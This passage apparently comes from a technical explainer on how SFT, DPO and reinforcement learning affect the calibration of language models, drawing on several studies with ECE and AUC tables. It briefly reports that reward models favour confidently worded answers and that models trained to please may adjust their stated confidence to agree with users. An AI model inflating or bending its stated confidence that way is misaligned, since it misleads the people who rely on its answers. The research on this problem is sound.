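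*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) held the data fixed as well, training Qwen3-4B with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse. However, the DPO pairs for mathematics and trivia questions were very different from ordinary preference data, because the rejected response was an empty string.

According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR also raises confidence and makes existing overconfidence worse. But much of the calibration error existed before RLVR, since the models in that study already had ECEs above 0.3 on mathematics benchmarks.

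### Why DPO overshoots on the same data

SFT minimizes a proper loss, one that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. DPO's loss is not proper for the model's own probabilities, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the miscalibration to this.

Suppose a model can't distinguish the questions in a group of two-option questions, and the first option is right in 70 percent of them. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives the first option a probability of 70 percent. DPO sharpens this 70:30 split just as it sharpens a split among annotators. With $\beta=0.05$, the value in *Know When You're Wrong*, and a reference model that gives both options the same probability, the optimal odds are roughly 23 million to one, so the model would be almost certain of the first option even though it is wrong for 30 percent of the questions.

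Real training stops far short of this optimum, but the push toward overconfidence doesn't depend on any change in rank.

Soft preference learning (SPL), which weakens the sharpening, also improves calibration. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves that setting SPL's coefficient $\alpha$ to 1 makes the loss a proper loss weighted by the reference model's probabilities. In the example, this returns the optimal confidence to 70 percent.

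Slocum and colleagues tested SPL on a Mistral-7B model already trained with SFT. Ordinary DPO made calibration worse than it was after SFT on both TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. As they raised the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, calibration error fell and soon dropped below the SFT model's. Accuracy stayed similar, and models with a ratio slightly above 1 were both more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO model.

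For one-letter answers, the optimal SPL policy is the optimal DPO policy with its logits divided by $\alpha/\beta$. This division can't change which letter is most likely, so the small gain in accuracy means that SPL changed something besides the scale of the logits.

### What one temperature can repair

If a model's logits for two possible answers differ by 2, its confidence in the higher-scoring answer is 88 percent. Doubling all logits widens the gap to 4 and raises the confidence to 98 percent, but doesn't change the answer or the accuracy. If the model is right on 88 percent of such questions, its ECE on them rises from zero to 0.10.

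Temperature scaling reverses this kind of error. It divides every logit $z_i$ by one number $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Temperature scaling divides the logits by $\tau$, which researchers fit on questions with known answers. The division happens after the network has computed its hidden states, so it doesn't change them or their rank. Any error that temperature scaling removes can therefore be corrected without recovering lost dimensions.

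In Xiao and colleagues' main test, it removed 42 to 60 percent of the expected calibration error (ECE). Their own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers.

| Model | ECE, untreated | With temperature scaling | With CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
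| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

CFT's advantage may not be reliable. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same researchers, tested CFT on the same four models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, using different settings and a somewhat different mix of questions. CFT's ECE was about 0.24 on every model, even though the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks.

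Temperature scaling did better in that study, but only when it was fitted on data similar to the test data. The next table compares a temperature fitted on exam questions with one fitted on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, to test transfer. The last column uses a smaller test set from the same benchmarks.

| Model | ECE, untreated | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from exam questions |
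|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A single temperature removed roughly half to seven-eighths of the calibration error when it was fitted on suitable data, but made two of the four models worse when it was fitted on the wrong data. If alignment had multiplied all logits by a constant, one temperature would correct the calibration on every kind of question. The amount of sharpening must therefore vary between kinds of question. This is a more complicated change than rescaling, but it still doesn't imply that dimensions are missing.

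Jin and colleagues' method, CALM, adjusts the model during fine-tuning to make its predictions less concentrated. In the transfer test, it reduced the ECE of all four models to between 0.038 and 0.105, but it also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8 to 51.6 percent.

The apparent severity of the overconfidence also depends on the format. The untreated Mistral model had a calibration error of 0.335 on letter choices, but only 0.074 on free-form trivia questions, with confidence measured by repeated sampling. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions differ too, but the larger error clearly doesn't carry over to everything the model does.

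Even extreme probabilities can retain useful information. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini returned a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7 percent of MMLU questions. The paper transformed the scores of several models and then recalibrated them, and the average ECE fell below 5 percent on most benchmarks.

### Rewards for confident wording

Stated confidence needs a separate explanation, because a model can write "Confidence: 9" whatever probabilities it gives to its answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. They compared a Llama 3 8B model before and after PPO and a Tülu 2 7B model before and after DPO. The SFT versions gave a range of scores, while both preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near 10.

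To find the cause, Leng and colleagues ran reward models on two copies of the same RewardBench response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The models consistently gave a higher reward to the confident copy, even when annotators had rejected the response. The DPO-trained Tülu model had the same bias when the researchers used its log-ratios as rewards.

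They corrected the bias by fine-tuning the reward model on such copies with a new loss that rewards high stated confidence on chosen responses and low stated confidence on rejected ones. PPO with the corrected reward model lowered the ECE on GSM8K by 6.44 percentage points for Llama 3 8B, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

A control run with the same confidence prompts but the original reward model ended up less well calibrated, so the improvement came from the reward. This is good evidence that biased rewards cause at least part of the stated overconfidence. Leng and colleagues did not measure the hidden states.

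*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists further causes. Models trained to please may adjust their confidence to agree with the user. Most benchmarks also give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

### What lost dimensions would do to confidence

Collapse could harm calibration only if questions the model tends to get right became hard to distinguish inside the network from questions it tends to get wrong. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar two-option questions. Its logit gap is 4 on familiar questions and 0.5 on unfamiliar ones, which gives confidences of 98 and 62 percent that match its accuracy. The table compares doubling the logits with losing the distinction, so that every question gets a gap of 4. Neither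 change affects accuracy.

| | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 62% | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Logits doubled | 99.97% | 73% | 0.06 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Distinction lost | 98% | 98% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |

AUC here is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. In the last row, a temperature of about 2.9 lowers every confidence to 80 percent, the average accuracy. The ECE is then zero, but confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A good ECE after temperature scaling can't rule out collapse, so researchers should look at AUC as well. Changing the temperature doesn't affect AUC when there are two options, but with more options it can change how some questions rank by confidence, and so change AUC.

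AUC does sometimes fall. Leng and colleagues report that the AUC of stated confidence was generally lower after ordinary PPO than after SFT. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, also makes models worse at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Rescaling confidence doesn't change AUC, so a change of scale can't explain all of the damage.

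However, both papers attribute poor calibration to the training signal. GRPO scores each sampled answer by comparing its reward with those of other samples for the same question, without accounting for the model's confidence. The proposed replacement accounts for the model's uncertainty and achieves both high accuracy and better calibration. AUC also improved when Leng and colleagues corrected the rewards. Either change could also have affected the hidden states, so these results weaken the case for collapse as the cause but don't rule it out.

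Effective rank would be a poor way to detect this problem. The rescaled probabilities of A, B, C and D depend only on the differences between four logits, so they depend on at most three directions of the final hidden state. A model could lose many other dimensions of that state without changing its multiple-choice confidence. The variation in those three directions could also disappear with the effective rank of a 4,096-dimensional state hardly changing. A collapse in an earlier layer could do more harm, because later layers can't recover information that no longer reaches them.

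### Preference collapse and neural collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, a term that refers to sharpened output probabilities, not to representations. They argue that the sharpening spreads from training pairs to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one letter whether or not it is right. They did not measure hidden states or rank. Vicuna is also overconfident, even though it had no preference training.

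Neural collapse does concern representations. It can occur when developers keep training a classifier long after it gets every training example right. Each class's last-layer vectors merge into one point, as in class collapse, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. With four answer letters, these vectors would span only three dimensions. All questions answered "A" would then get almost the same confidence, as in the last row of the table above. Once the vectors have merged, the loss can keep falling only if the logits grow, so the model would naturally become overconfident.

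Neural collapse is less likely in preference training because it usually makes few passes over the data, and long responses don't fall into a small set of classes. Training on one-word answers would be closer to the conditions that produce collapse. None of these calibration studies measured neural collapse, so they provide no evidence that it causes the calibration error.

The available rank measurements also don't fit a simple collapse explanation. In Tülu 3.1, effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell only during RLVR. DPO worsened calibration in the Mistral and Qwen comparisons, so if rank changes the same way in those models, calibration can worsen while the model uses more dimensions. Calibration also worsened during RLVR, the stage where rank fell, but these two results again come from different models.

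### Can probes still find the right answer?

A probe trained on hidden states could show whether an aligned model still represents the difference between right and wrong answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) used hidden states to pick the correct answer from several candidates. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy ranged from 62.8 to 82.5 percent depending on the layer, compared with 48.0 percent when the model answered without examples. The best layer was about 70 percent of the way through the network.

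This suggests that the distinction survives in at least one aligned model. But the layer was chosen on the same questions that gave the 82.5 percent, so the figure is optimistic. The paper's full title also ends with "Mostly Not". Picking the right candidate is also a different task from predicting whether the model's own answer is right. Without the same measurement on the base model, we can't tell whether alignment weakened the signal.

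*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) comes close to the missing experiment. For a small web-browsing agent, it computes effective rank and the entropy of next-token predictions from the same stored hidden states. It also counts how often one token receives nearly all the probability. These measurements cover rank and confidence but not calibration, which also depends on whether the answers were right.

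Such a study of SFT and DPO checkpoints would separate the explanations if it also measured correctness. If rank, AUC and the accuracy of a newly trained probe all fell together, lost dimensions would be a serious candidate explanation. If AUC fell but the probe stayed accurate, the hidden states would still contain the information, but the model's output would not reflect it.
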